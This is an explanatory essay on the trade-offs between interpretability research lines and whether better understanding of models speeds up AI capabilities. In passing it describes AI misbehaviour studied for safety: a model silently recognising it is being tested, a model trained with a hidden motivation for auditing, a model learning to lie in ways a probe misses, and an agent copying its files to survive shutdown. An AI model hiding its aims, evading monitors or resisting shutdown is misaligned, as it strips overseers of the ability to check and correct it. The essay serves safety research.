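# Which interpretability research is safer to pursue: the trade-offs between lines of work

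## What interpretability research does and how it could cause harm

Interpretability is research that explains an AI system's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Older texts often call it "transparency". Its main subjects today are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many interpretability researchers want to make these systems safe. If engineers could see how a model arrives at its answers, they might catch a dangerous model before anybody relied on it. Some researchers who share that aim think that parts of the work also do harm, but they disagree about which parts, largely because they have different harms in mind.

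### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which recombines the numbers. Weights are the settings that determine how each layer recombines them. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate results, which the network recomputes for every input. Weights and activations together make up the model internals.

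The developer can print out every weight and activation, but no person chose those numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed how people "grow" AI models rather than design them as they do other machines.

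Training can produce networks that work in unexpected ways. Researchers once trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock face, and discovered only afterward that it used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Single neurons (one neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations) are also usually hard to interpret, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis may explain this. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern spread across many neurons, and that this works because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

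### The main lines of work

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model agrees. The model may never have learned the right answer, or its internals may encode Canberra but it has learned to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. The reply reads the same in both cases. Asking whether the model "believes" what it says means asking whether its internals mark a statement as false while its output asserts it, and the word implies nothing about consciousness.

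A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether a concept is present. Here the researcher would run the model over thousands of true and false statements, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a weighted sum w · h + b that is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the sum is negative while the model agrees with the claim about Sydney, the model probably has the correct information. But probes detect correlations, so a probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies falsehood in the examples. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a probe can score well on activations that play no part in producing the output.

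Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that starts without a list of concepts. It approximates activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and almost every strength f is zero. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, so that they could look at the moment of agreement and find, say, a "false claim" feature switched on. But the approximation loses a good deal of information. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced real activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

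*Circuit analysis* is the clearest case of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a network has learned. Its standard tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. For example, the user might insist in one prompt that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and in the other just ask what the capital is. A researcher could locate the components that make the model agree with an insistent user by copying activations from the second run into the first, one component at a time, until the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra". Those components and the connections between them form a circuit. Most published circuits are for tasks that researchers picked because they were simple.

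*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations directly, so it can be used to control a model as well as to study it. If v is a direction that seems to represent truth, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv as the model runs, where α sets how much of v is added, and checks whether the model now corrects the user. A change in the answer is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, and a probe alone cannot provide that evidence.

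Language models can now do some of the work of interpreting activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of the model under study turns an activation into a short text explanation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is accurate. In the Sydney case, the explanation might mention Canberra. Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the method to tests of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while it writes code. In 16% of these tests, the explanations showed signs that Claude had recognised it was being tested, although Claude never said so. But the explanations can be wrong. Some mention details that appear nowhere in the transcript, and errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than these.

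All these methods start from an ordinary trained network, but other researchers build models to be interpretable from the start. A decision tree is an old example, since a person can read every branch. A newer one is the concept bottleneck model, which routes each decision through concepts that people chose beforehand. A chatbot built this way might have to assign a value to "the user's claim is true" before it composed a reply, and that value would be more likely to affect the answer than a direction that somebody found in a network's activations after training. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to force networks to have readable activations performed worse than ordinary training, and superposition returned anyway.

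These lines of work also differ in scope and in who reads their output. *Targeted* work studies one safety-relevant property, such as lying, while *ambitious* work seeks a general understanding of models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for research that it can test on concrete safety tasks. A *human-legible* tool produces output for a person to read and judge, and an *AI-legible* tool produces output that an AI system can use to understand itself or another model. Many tools are both. AI-legibility matters more as *automated interpretability*, in which AI systems do some or all of the work, becomes more common.

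### The hoped-for benefits

An auditor with access to a model's internals could look for hidden aims before its release. Anthropic tried this on a version of Claude that it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor using natural language autoencoders, without the training data, identified the motivation 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% when using only other interpretability tools.

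Monitoring would apply the same scrutiny during everyday use, for instance by raising an alert whenever a lie-detecting probe activates. Debugging means tracing a fault to its cause. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the written explanations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible.

Interpretability may also help people learn new things about other fields from AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes that AI has improved the prediction of DNA and protein sequence data without giving people much biological insight, and he expects interpretability to help provide that insight. In chess, researchers have already extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

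In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability research had produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in the real world. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Four routes to harm

The most familiar worry is that insight into models makes them more capable. An engineer who learns which parts of a model's computation have no effect on the answer can skip them, which makes the model faster. Sharkey and colleagues list faster models and better training among the field's goals. When research with another purpose unintentionally increases what AI systems can do, safety researchers call the increase a *capabilities externality*.

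Insight could also help AI systems improve themselves without a human engineer. Researchers have already used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, though this did not change either model's abilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) gives the example of a system that could both explain its own neurons and write code. Such a system might use the explanations to build a better version of itself, which could then do the same.

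Another problem is that using a tool in training spoils it as a check. *Training on internals* means using a model's internals to shape its training, for example by rewarding what a probe reports. If developers penalise a model each time the lie-detecting probe fires, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in a way that leaves different traces in the activations, which the probe misses. The probe stops firing in both cases, so the developers can no longer use it as a *held-out check*, a test kept out of training so that its result remains independent evidence. Even Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by a company that wants to use interpretability in training, acknowledges that naive versions fail in this way.

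Finally, interpretability research can do harm by achieving too little. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by saying that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false. A regulator who believed it might have dropped a safeguard that was still needed. Unsuccessful research can also divert effort, as when a researcher spends five years on a method that never works instead of on one that might.

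### Asking "less risky" by which route

A line of work can be safe by one of these routes and risky by another, so a claim that some research is "less risky" means little unless its author specifies the route. Mckernon and Shovelain consider the study of the clock-arithmetic network unlikely to have direct uses in building stronger models because it is so narrow, but that narrowness also exposes it to the criticism that it diverts effort. Probes explain little about how a model works, so they would help a capabilities engineer less than a full account of a circuit would. But they use so little compute that they can run at every step of training, which makes it natural to train against them. Natural language autoencoders have roughly the opposite profile. Anthropic says they use too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, but any language model can read their output as easily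 as a person can, and fluent text may persuade a reader even when it is wrong.

The harm a study does through any one route should be compared with the study's safety benefits and with what would have happened without it. Suppose a study of sycophancy yields a trick that makes training slightly cheaper. The trick is a capabilities externality, but if the study also produced a reliable lie detector, it might well count as *differential progress*, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make it necessary. The study's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a commercial laboratory would have found the trick three months later, the study brought it forward by three months. The study likewise deserves less credit for the lie detector if someone else would soon have built one.

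### How the debate developed

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (June 2020) reviewed 29 directions for AI research and noted possible side effects of each. One direction was transparency, and they feared that transparency tools might let engineers build systems too complex for those tools to check.

A wider argument began in 2023 on LessWrong and its sister forums, where many AI safety researchers post. In April, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He still supported the field, but asked researchers to keep their work closed to the extent that it could significantly advance capabilities, and to share it within a network of people committed to not using it that way. Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author posting as LawrenceC discussed whether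 to publish mechanistic work, and Nicholas Kross published *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023) on 28 May. In August, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) questioned the field's usefulness, arguing that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it.

The dispute over training on model internals intensified in February 2026, after Goodfire set out its plans. Benson (2026), in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, asked whether the company was using what safety researchers call "The Most Forbidden Technique", since optimisation pressure on an interpretability method eventually degrades it. Nanda objected to the taboo in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), calling this a normal area of safety research and one he had worked in himself. He wanted the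 research done because he did not know whether using the technique in the most advanced models would do more good than harm. Another post from that month, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, defended a version modelled on human social instincts as "not-obviously-doomed", but conceded that it might not be viable at all.

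## The case that better understanding makes AI more powerful

Most people who make this case support interpretability research, and some of them work in the field. They think most of the knowledge that would make a powerful AI system safe would also help someone build a more powerful one. If they are right, interpretability research becomes more dangerous as it improves, whatever the researchers intend.

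### Tools that help engineers build what they cannot check

In an early version of this argument, Critch and Krueger worry that transparency tools would let engineers build systems too complex to check. Engineers who understand their systems better can make them safer, but they can also make them more complicated. Critch and Krueger are concerned about what happens as these systems approach "prepotence", the point at which an AI system would change the world at least as much as humanity has and humanity could not stop it. If the tools fail on systems that advanced, they will have brought the danger closer without helping anyone manage it.

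Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers can build systems with 100 interacting parts unaided and 1,000 parts with transparency tools, but the tools can only establish that a system is safe if it has 500 parts or fewer. The tools improve safety for systems of up to 500 parts, but they also let engineers build larger systems that nobody can check. So the tools do harm only if they let engineers build more complex systems than they can check, and if somebody then builds one. Critch and Krueger present this as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

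Critch and Krueger raised a related concern about theory. A good theory of how well a reasoner can do with limited computing power would predict the results of some machine learning experiments, so researchers could skip them and the whole field would move faster. It might also inspire more efficient learning algorithms. They thought it unclear whether such advances would raise or lower the risk to humanity overall.

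In a LessWrong discussion three years later, one commenter described the transparency problem as a cycle. Researchers learn something about how networks work, somebody uses it to design a better architecture or to scale up, and researchers are left with a more complicated network that they again don't understand. On this view, a person could understand every component and still not understand the AI system built from them.

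### From understanding to capability

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) gave a fuller argument in April 2023. A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalled that they wrote it partly because people on Twitter feared that a new architecture, H3, had come from interpretability research.

The argument starts from the premise that people can improve a system more easily when they understand it, as better biology led to better medicine. An attempt to make a neural network more readable might also make it more capable, or a finding about one network might give someone else the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might also save time, since a developer who could reliably tell whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer rounds of training to teach it.

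*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, says that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to others in the text, led to many fundamental improvements. It adds that such study may be informal and rely on intuition and experiment, unlike the highly structured analysis that dominates interpretability research. The example is therefore good evidence that understanding helps, but weaker evidence that reverse-engineering does. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves acknowledge that most past advances came from broad insights combined with trial and error.

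The argument also depends on how much understanding safety requires. Lucius Bushnaq, then working on interpretability at the research organisation Apollo, sets a very high standard in his debate with Segerie, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. To align a model properly and detect deception, he thinks, researchers probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without training a network, that performs about as well as GPT-2. They would have to know what a trained model's weights do and write instructions that do the same thing.

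Bushnaq expects that knowing enough to write GPT-2 by hand would carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Engineers found today's architectures largely by guesswork, and he sees little sign that these are close to the best that available hardware and data allow. Someone who could write GPT-2 by hand could presumably also see where its design is inefficient.

In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023), Connor Leahy argues that even a full account of a model would not be enough to predict the behaviour of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expects such a system to keep learning after its release and to do much of its thinking outside the model, in its environment. Predicting its behaviour would also require understanding that environment and how the system learns. Safety therefore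 requires even deeper understanding, and pursuing it leaves more room for capability gains.

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that an interpretability tool's potential for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If both are proportional to the depth of understanding a project provides, and the ratio between them is the same for every project, a researcher could reduce the danger only by choosing work that provides less understanding, which would also do less for safety.

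A commenter on their post reached the same conclusion from a standard much like Bushnaq's. The commenter wanted to understand AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough to rewrite its method by hand and discard the neural network, and described the whole subject as "all one tech tree", after the charts in strategy games that show which discoveries must come before others. Quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs, and the commenter doubted that the theory of neural networks has separate branches for building a powerful AI system and for aiming it at a chosen goal. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* presents a similar picture as a reason for enthusiasm, calling interpretability and the training methods that the company builds on it "an extremely deep tech tree" worth exploring.

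### Why the capability gains might come first

Interpretability research can be worth doing even if its capability gains grow in proportion to its safety gains. If each year of work brought powerful AI one month closer but also moved safety forward by a year, the work would be well worth doing however long that ratio held. An argument that the research is harmful therefore also needs some reason to think that the capability gains will arrive earlier or matter more than the safety gains.

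The tech-tree comment gives a reason to expect them earlier. Its writer thinks that aiming a powerful system is harder than building one, so anyone who solved alignment would have worked out most of how to build strong AI along the way, perhaps by accident. Other people could then use that part before the alignment work was finished.

Leahy gives a different, institutional reason. He thinks most mechanistic interpretability will lead to capabilities rather than oversight, because companies have no incentive to turn down a capability gain or to submit to monitoring and control. He calls the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and believes it currently does more to make AI companies look safe than to reduce existential risk. He also says much of his view follows from poor coordination and the drawbacks of publishing in an adversarial environment, so he might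 judge the same research less harshly if coordination were better.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the incentives affect research. Two commenters in the 2023 discussion held different views about Anthropic's interpretability team, but neither offered evidence from inside the company. One guessed that the team felt substantial pressure to produce work that would excite colleagues who cared about capabilities. The other thought that the team probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research directions.

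Nate Soares makes a more cautious case than Leahy does, and a more cautious one than the title of his post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, might suggest. He wants the field to grow and recognises that secrecy would hinder it. In April 2023 he guessed that interpretability was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded enough to make a strategic difference, it would begin to stumble on serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He thought researchers would need to start working privately before that happened.

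Soares also allows that open publication could, in principle, bring powerful AI sooner and still improve humanity's chances, though he suspects that in practice it does not. He thinks keeping direct capabilities research private is much more important, and that campaigners for secrecy should focus on that long before they turn to interpretability. His main aim was to keep people willing to say that a trade-off exists, and he left researchers to weigh it themselves. He did not say how they could tell when the time for closed research had come, which matters more as the field advances because his reassuring guess applied only to the field as it stood in 2023.

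### Why a harmless record is weak evidence

Interpretability has been around for years without making AI much more powerful. Hobbhahn and Chan agreed in 2023 that work on concrete networks had led to very few capability gains. Proportionality would also lead us to expect this record, because if researchers still understand little about networks, their findings should do little for capabilities and equally little for safety. Bushnaq attributes the lack of harm so far largely to how bad current interpretability is, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* likewise warns that success in using it for safety could be useful for capabilities.

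The record would also be hard to interpret if, as Hobbhahn and Chan argue, the effects of research findings are heavy-tailed, meaning that most findings change almost nothing and a few change a great deal. The paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, probably affected the whole field. A breakthrough in understanding superposition might likewise let engineers build transformers that need a tenth of the computing power. A few decisions about what to publish would then account for most of the risk, and a researcher who has released five minor results without trouble would have learned little about what a major one would do.

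Suppose that 1 interpretability paper in 20 is dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that ten papers in a row are harmless is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a reader initially thinks it equally likely that 1 paper in 20 is dangerous and that none are, then after ten harmless papers they should still give the dangerous possibility a probability of about 37%. If 1 in 20 is dangerous, the chance of an unbroken run of harmless papers doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 59.

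Even that calculation overstates how reassuring the clean record is, because it assumes that people can tell at once whether a paper was harmful. The tech-tree commenter expects that they would often know only years later, when the field had worked out everything it could do with an insight. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend caution by default because researchers cannot take back a paper they later regret publishing.

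Heavy tails alone do not favour secrecy, however. Hobbhahn and Chan note that the benefits are heavy-tailed too, so a withheld paper might have been the one most important for safety. And if a record without harm could never be evidence against the position, the record could not support it either. Its supporters have to rely on their reasons for expecting danger, above all on proportionality.

### Does proportionality follow from the evidence?

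Hobbhahn and Chan think proportionality is likely because better tools yield better insights, which are useful for both safety and capabilities. This reasoning supports a weaker claim, that research with more safety value *tends* to have more capability value. It does not show that the ratio between the two is the same for every project, and their own advice implies that it varies. They suggest deciding whether to publish by comparing how much the work helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities, a comparison that would always give the same answer if the ratio never varied.

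They rank some kinds of work by risk, with foundational insights as the riskiest, detection methods such as probes as less risky, and further examples of an established finding as very low-risk. But this ranking cannot settle the dispute, because anyone who believes in proportionality can reply that the less risky work is also less useful.

The tech-tree commenter allows that some insights may help safety a bit more than capabilities, but thinks researchers probably could not tell in advance which ones. This is a more modest claim than saying the ratio of safety to capabilities benefits is fixed, but its practical implications are nearly the same, because researchers cannot choose projects by a difference that nobody can see until years after publication. To refute this claim, critics would have to show that people can predict the ratio, not just find a few projects that turned out well.

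Some evidence suggests that they can predict it at least roughly. Stephen Casper pointed out to Hobbhahn and Chan that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them worse at their tasks. His examples include separating concepts inside the network and forcing information through a bottleneck. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, although one design had barely reduced performance. If such techniques improve safety, they do so while reducing capability, which strict proportionality rules out.

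But the argument depends heavily on that "if". Superposition tends to return in networks that researchers force into a readable form, so the gain in safety may have been small too. And engineers may still learn something from a technique that weakens the network it is tested on, and use it to improve the next one.

Bushnaq's standard is even harder to test. Nobody has written anything like GPT-2 by hand, so nobody knows whether a person who could do it would also know how to build something much better. Nobody has shown that safety requires that much understanding, either. Anthropic's researchers traced the language-switching in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data without being able to write Claude by hand. With only this partial understanding, the repair made the model slightly more reliable. It also made the model slightly more capable, since a chatbot that answers in the right language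 is a better product, so the case gives proportionality some support at a shallow level. But Bushnaq was concerned with detecting deception, and fixing an ordinary fault is weak evidence about whether the same methods would expose a capable system that was hiding its aims.

The evidence supports a link between understanding and capability, but not the claim that the ratio of safety value to capability value is the same for every project. How much of the position holds depends on how deep an understanding safety requires, and on whether anyone can identify in advance the projects with the most safety value relative to their capability value.

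### Why the position favours secrecy over a choice of topic

Researchers who worry that their work will advance AI capabilities could study something safer, or study the same thing and tell fewer people. Neel Nanda and Casper both argued in 2023 that researchers should usually have done something else if their work would be too harmful to publish. That advice works only if they can find another project with a better ratio of safety to capability. On the one-tech-tree view, no such project exists, because any project that is safe to publish is also too shallow to help much, but researchers can still control who learns their results.

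Because better understanding could make AI more powerful, some researchers have proposed closed research networks. Soares asked for one, and if he could coordinate everyone, it would be a large community whose members would not use their findings to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Bushnaq wants the field to prepare before it has anything to hide. He suggests vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least agreements based on honour rather than law, because he fears that researchers who put this off will lose time near the end, when they have the least to spare. Hobbhahn and Chan favour keeping only the riskier work within a small circle at first.

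Such a network would have to keep results from some of its members' own colleagues. If Leahy is right about incentives, an AI company that keeps an insight secret from its rivals can still use it in its next model. Casper suggests giving risky work to people who stand to gain nothing from any windfall. That would help, but it would exclude many people who work on interpretability at AI companies. Secrecy also slows the research, as defenders of open publication stress.

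A commenter under *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* who liked the idea of such a network said that somebody would also have to screen new members and keep track of existing ones, especially when capabilities-focused companies hired them. Even then, the commenter added, nobody could guarantee that the network would keep serving its purpose. One participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked how such a network would work beyond a single organisation and whether anybody had tried it. The commenter who had recommended it replied that, for lack of a better idea, they mostly meant keeping results within one research group, and that they had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations.

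## The case for choosing safer lines of interpretability work

A researcher with no trusted network to share results with can still choose what to study. That choice only helps if people can predict, at least roughly, which projects will do more for safety than for capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the research organisation Convergence Analysis think this is possible. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (July 2023), they try to steer the field towards less risky work and offer rules for recognising it.

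### Leaving, moving or staying

Mckernon and Shovelain give worried researchers three options. They can leave interpretability for a part of AI safety that has no use in building stronger models, or move to a safer sub-topic within interpretability. If they are confident that their project does more good than harm, they can instead continue cautiously, which means keeping up with the ways interpretability can improve capabilities, arguing for caution in public, and thinking about who should see each result.

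They compare a powerful insight to the smallpox virus. Smallpox had disappeared by 1980, but some high-security laboratories still keep samples in case scientists need them. They call the analogy imperfect. One difference is that researchers take their insights with them when they change jobs, whereas a laboratory can count its vials.

If safety researchers leave the field, companies will still have commercial reasons to continue the research, and they may do it less cautiously and publicise it more recklessly. Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that this matters little, because commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber safety-minded ones, and the people who leave could do a lot of good elsewhere. But their guess also weakens the reason for leaving, because a safety researcher who stays adds little to the danger if companies would find most of the capability gains anyway. The decision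 then depends mainly on whether that person would do more for safety inside the field or outside it.

They also consider a world in which somebody will deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what. Interpretability would be more valuable in that world because people would need to know what the system was doing and why, and its side effects on capabilities might hardly matter. Similarly, a commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expected a solution to superposition to do net harm if AGI is far off, but to look better the sooner AGI arrives, presumably because engineers would have less time to exploit the solution. Two researchers could therefore accept the same rules and still rank projects differently because they expect AGI at different times.

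### Tools for people and tools for AI systems

The best-known rule in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* is that interpretability to humans is much safer than interpretability to AI. An AI system might use an explanation to improve itself, while a person who reads it still has to do the engineering. One commenter agreed and saw AI systems that interpret other AI systems as a clear path to automating AI research, but thought this was already well under way and might be inevitable.

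The rule's weakest point is that AI systems may also read the output of tools intended for humans, such as the plain English that natural language autoencoders produce. Unlabelled graphs might be harder for an AI system to use, but they would also be harder for a human auditor. The rule therefore protects people only if developers can keep human-legible tools from helping AI systems improve themselves.

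### Values and plans

Mckernon and Shovelain also believe that working out an AI system's values is much safer than working out its plans, because someone could use knowledge of the plans to make the system plan better. For example, a researcher who discovers that a chess program wastes half its time on moves that never work can stop the waste and make the program play better. If the researcher instead discovers that the program prefers a risky win to a safe draw, they have learned about its aims but not how to make it search faster.

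Real systems may not separate so neatly. An AI agent that runs a company's servers might copy its own files to a spare machine, either as a routine backup or to survive a shutdown. The action is the same either way, and the natural way to tell the two apart is to find out what the agent plans to do with the copy. The same difficulty arises with anything useful for many purposes, such as money, access or computing power.

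Researchers might still detect a model's aim without following the reasoning that serves it. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden motivation, the auditor sometimes identified the motivation without a map of how the model planned. But Anthropic could check the answer because it had trained the model to have that motivation. If nobody knew the right answer, researchers would have to check a suspected aim against the model's later behavior, and its plans would again be useful evidence.

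The commenter on superposition made a similar distinction. This person strongly favoured research on models' values and how to influence them, and worried about attempts to find the optimisation algorithms that run inside networks. Finding those algorithms would help alignment a great deal but could help capabilities even more. Yet the commenter conceded that studying values might not be enough and that alignment might require finding the algorithms too, and suggested sharing such a discovery only with the alignment teams at AI companies and a trusted group outside them.

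### Narrow findings and general ones

An insight that applies to every large model can spread through the industry. Mckernon and Shovelain give the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found a new pattern in how model size should grow with available computing power. DeepMind used it to train a model that outperformed its competitors, and other companies could apply it to theirs. The paper measured models' performance from outside, so it is an example of how a general finding can spread, not of interpretability in the sense of explaining internals.

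A detailed account of one peculiar network is much less likely to apply to others, so they consider Nanda's analysis of the clock-arithmetic network fairly safe. They add that researchers doing such work may improve general techniques, which can have unforeseen uses. This is a serious weakness in the rule, because people who study tiny networks usually hope that their methods will work on bigger ones. If the methods do transfer, the project was not so narrow, and if nothing transfers, it has probably done little for safety. Nicholas Kross suspected in 2023 that research on toy models might be useless because such models are easy to interpret.

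Mckernon and Shovelain were undecided about symbol grounding. They don't define the term, but the reader quoted above took it to mean connecting a network's internals to symbols that clearly stand for specific concepts. Symbol grounding might help people convey human values to an AI system. But if the inflexible set of concepts that today's systems use to represent the world limits their abilities, symbol grounding might also remove that limit. It would add less danger if more computing power would remove the limit anyway.

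A model with clear symbols might be more capable than a model without them and still be easier to control. On this view, a gain in capability is acceptable if people gain enough control along with it.

### Whether people gain control

Kross had already put control at the centre in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*. Kross calls interpretability work dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable without making it more aligned with human goals, and thinks the key fact is whether the work gives people more control. Four rules of thumb follow:

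- Work is dangerous if it gives a sharper picture of a system's thoughts but no reliable way to change them.
- Work is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train. Kross compares this to making every graphics chip on Earth ten times as fast.
- Work is less dangerous if people use it to steer a system's behaviour.
- Work is less dangerous if people use it to make a system they rely on less powerful or less general, but safer.

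Kross explains the emphasis on steering with the example of a self-driving car about to hit a wall, where a better estimate of the angle of impact would not help the passenger. But Kross does not dismiss seeing, since nobody can learn to steer a boat without knowing where it is.

Kross extends the argument with a thought experiment about a sealed laboratory whose researchers read everyone else's work but release nothing. If they build large models, they probably advance capabilities there. If they only study existing models, they do less damage, but nobody outside can use their safety results. If they share results with a few leading companies, those companies may use them to build stronger models, and if they publish, everyone can. Kross concludes that any of these choices can speed up capabilities or waste alignment donors' money. The experiment shows why secrecy can't replace a good choice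 of project, although it assumes that companies would use the results more readily for capabilities than for safety.

Kross's rule against mere pictures seems too strict for monitoring. A deception probe may not let engineers change a model's thoughts, but a company could still refuse to release the model if the probe flags deception. Whether a tool gives people control depends partly on what they are willing and able to do with a warning.

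Research on steering models also has commercial uses, because businesses want control over models too. In 2023, Nanda gave the example of using interpretability to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. He thought this could easily increase both capabilities and alignment, and that researchers should try it anyway. A model that follows instructions more closely is safer when a careful person uses it, but it is also more useful to everyone else.

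The preference for work that gives people control can even conflict with the preference for work on values over work on plans. Kross describes a proposal by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and rewrite the goal. If it worked, people would have an unusual degree of control, but they would first have to find the search machinery, and the commenter on superposition wanted to restrict that discovery.

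A reader objected that Kross defined danger as a trade-off between capability and alignment but wrote rules that classify some work as dangerous without weighing the two. Kross replied that the definition and the rules are consistent because most interpretability work makes powerful models more efficient to train or use. This reply doesn't address how large the effects on capability and alignment are. Under the rule on training costs, even the imagined sycophancy study described earlier would count as dangerous, however useful its lie detector was.

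### Targeted and ambitious work

The commenter on superposition combined these concerns into a case against unfocused research during a discussion of H3, a language-model architecture whose designers credited Anthropic's work on in-context learning. The commenter argued that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and that more people work on them. On this view, researchers who explore models without a particular safety question will mostly discover capability insights, because more of those are easy to find. Studying only values will produce fewer findings, but a larger share of them will help with alignment.

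As evidence, the commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said that the capability papers that drew on interpretability all seemed to rely on Anthropic's findings about how transformers work in general. A smaller group that studied values had produced activation additions, a form of steering. This was the only new alignment method the commenter knew of that had come from interpretability.

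Another participant said that inference-time intervention, a similar steering technique, had drawn on research into a model that plays the board game Othello, though this person was recalling private correspondence. Someone else mentioned work on editing what models know. If the Othello account is right, studying a game-playing model helped produce a safety technique, which counts against choosing only projects with an obvious safety target.

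Lawrence Chan replied that it was unfair of the commenter to fault ambitious work for not fixing a concrete problem, because the researchers doing it are trying to gain a general understanding of models. He said a critic should instead show that such an understanding is impossible, that current work isn't leading to it, or that it would be useless. Chan agreed that anyone trying to solve a specific problem, such as deception, should work on that problem directly. But he thought the case for ambitious work was good enough to justify some investment.

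The commenter answered that ambitious research can still be targeted. For example, researchers could study deception in great depth and publish only the findings that bear on it. Another participant doubted that targeted work would contribute much to a full solution, because they thought ambitious work was better at uncovering problems nobody knew to look for.

This participant also questioned whether new insights help capabilities more just because capabilities are easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers have ten independent ways to overcome an obstacle, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, so an eleventh adds only about 0.05 percentage points. If safety researchers have no way to detect deception, a first method with the same odds raises their chance of having one by 50 points. This argument is strong where engineers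 need only one solution, but weaker where gains add up, since a company can use several ways of speeding up training in the same model.

Research aimed at a narrow safety goal is not guaranteed to be safe either. One participant worried about research into when language models show situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances), because somebody could use the findings to make models much more aware. Someone replied that such a person could probably learn more from ordinary behavioural tests. If so, the danger comes mainly from the topic and would exist without interpretability.

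*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later recommended concrete goals for a different reason, that researchers can easily fool themselves. It recommends that they measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test connected to a real safety goal. One example is a project to suppress models' awareness of being tested, so that evaluations are more informative. The paper also allows exploratory projects that begin with curiosity. That position is easier to defend than a ban on exploration, and it doesn't depend on forecasts of capability gains.

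### Models that people can read from the start

Researchers could also choose between lines of work by how they affect a model's performance. Casper observed that readable networks often perform worse, as do networks that have been compressed or trained on deliberately difficult inputs, though some architectures and tools for editing models are exceptions. Methods that reduce performance are of little help to engineers who want a stronger model, and Casper thought it might be especially important to publish them.

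One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* proposed building models that are as interpretable as possible and quite unlike the strongest ones, so that improvements would not carry over. These models would be more limited but still useful. The commenter favoured spectral methods, such as PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Spectral methods analyse the mathematical structure of a network or table of numbers. The commenter already preferred them for certain problems in cryptography, but didn't know how to make them replace deep neural networks.

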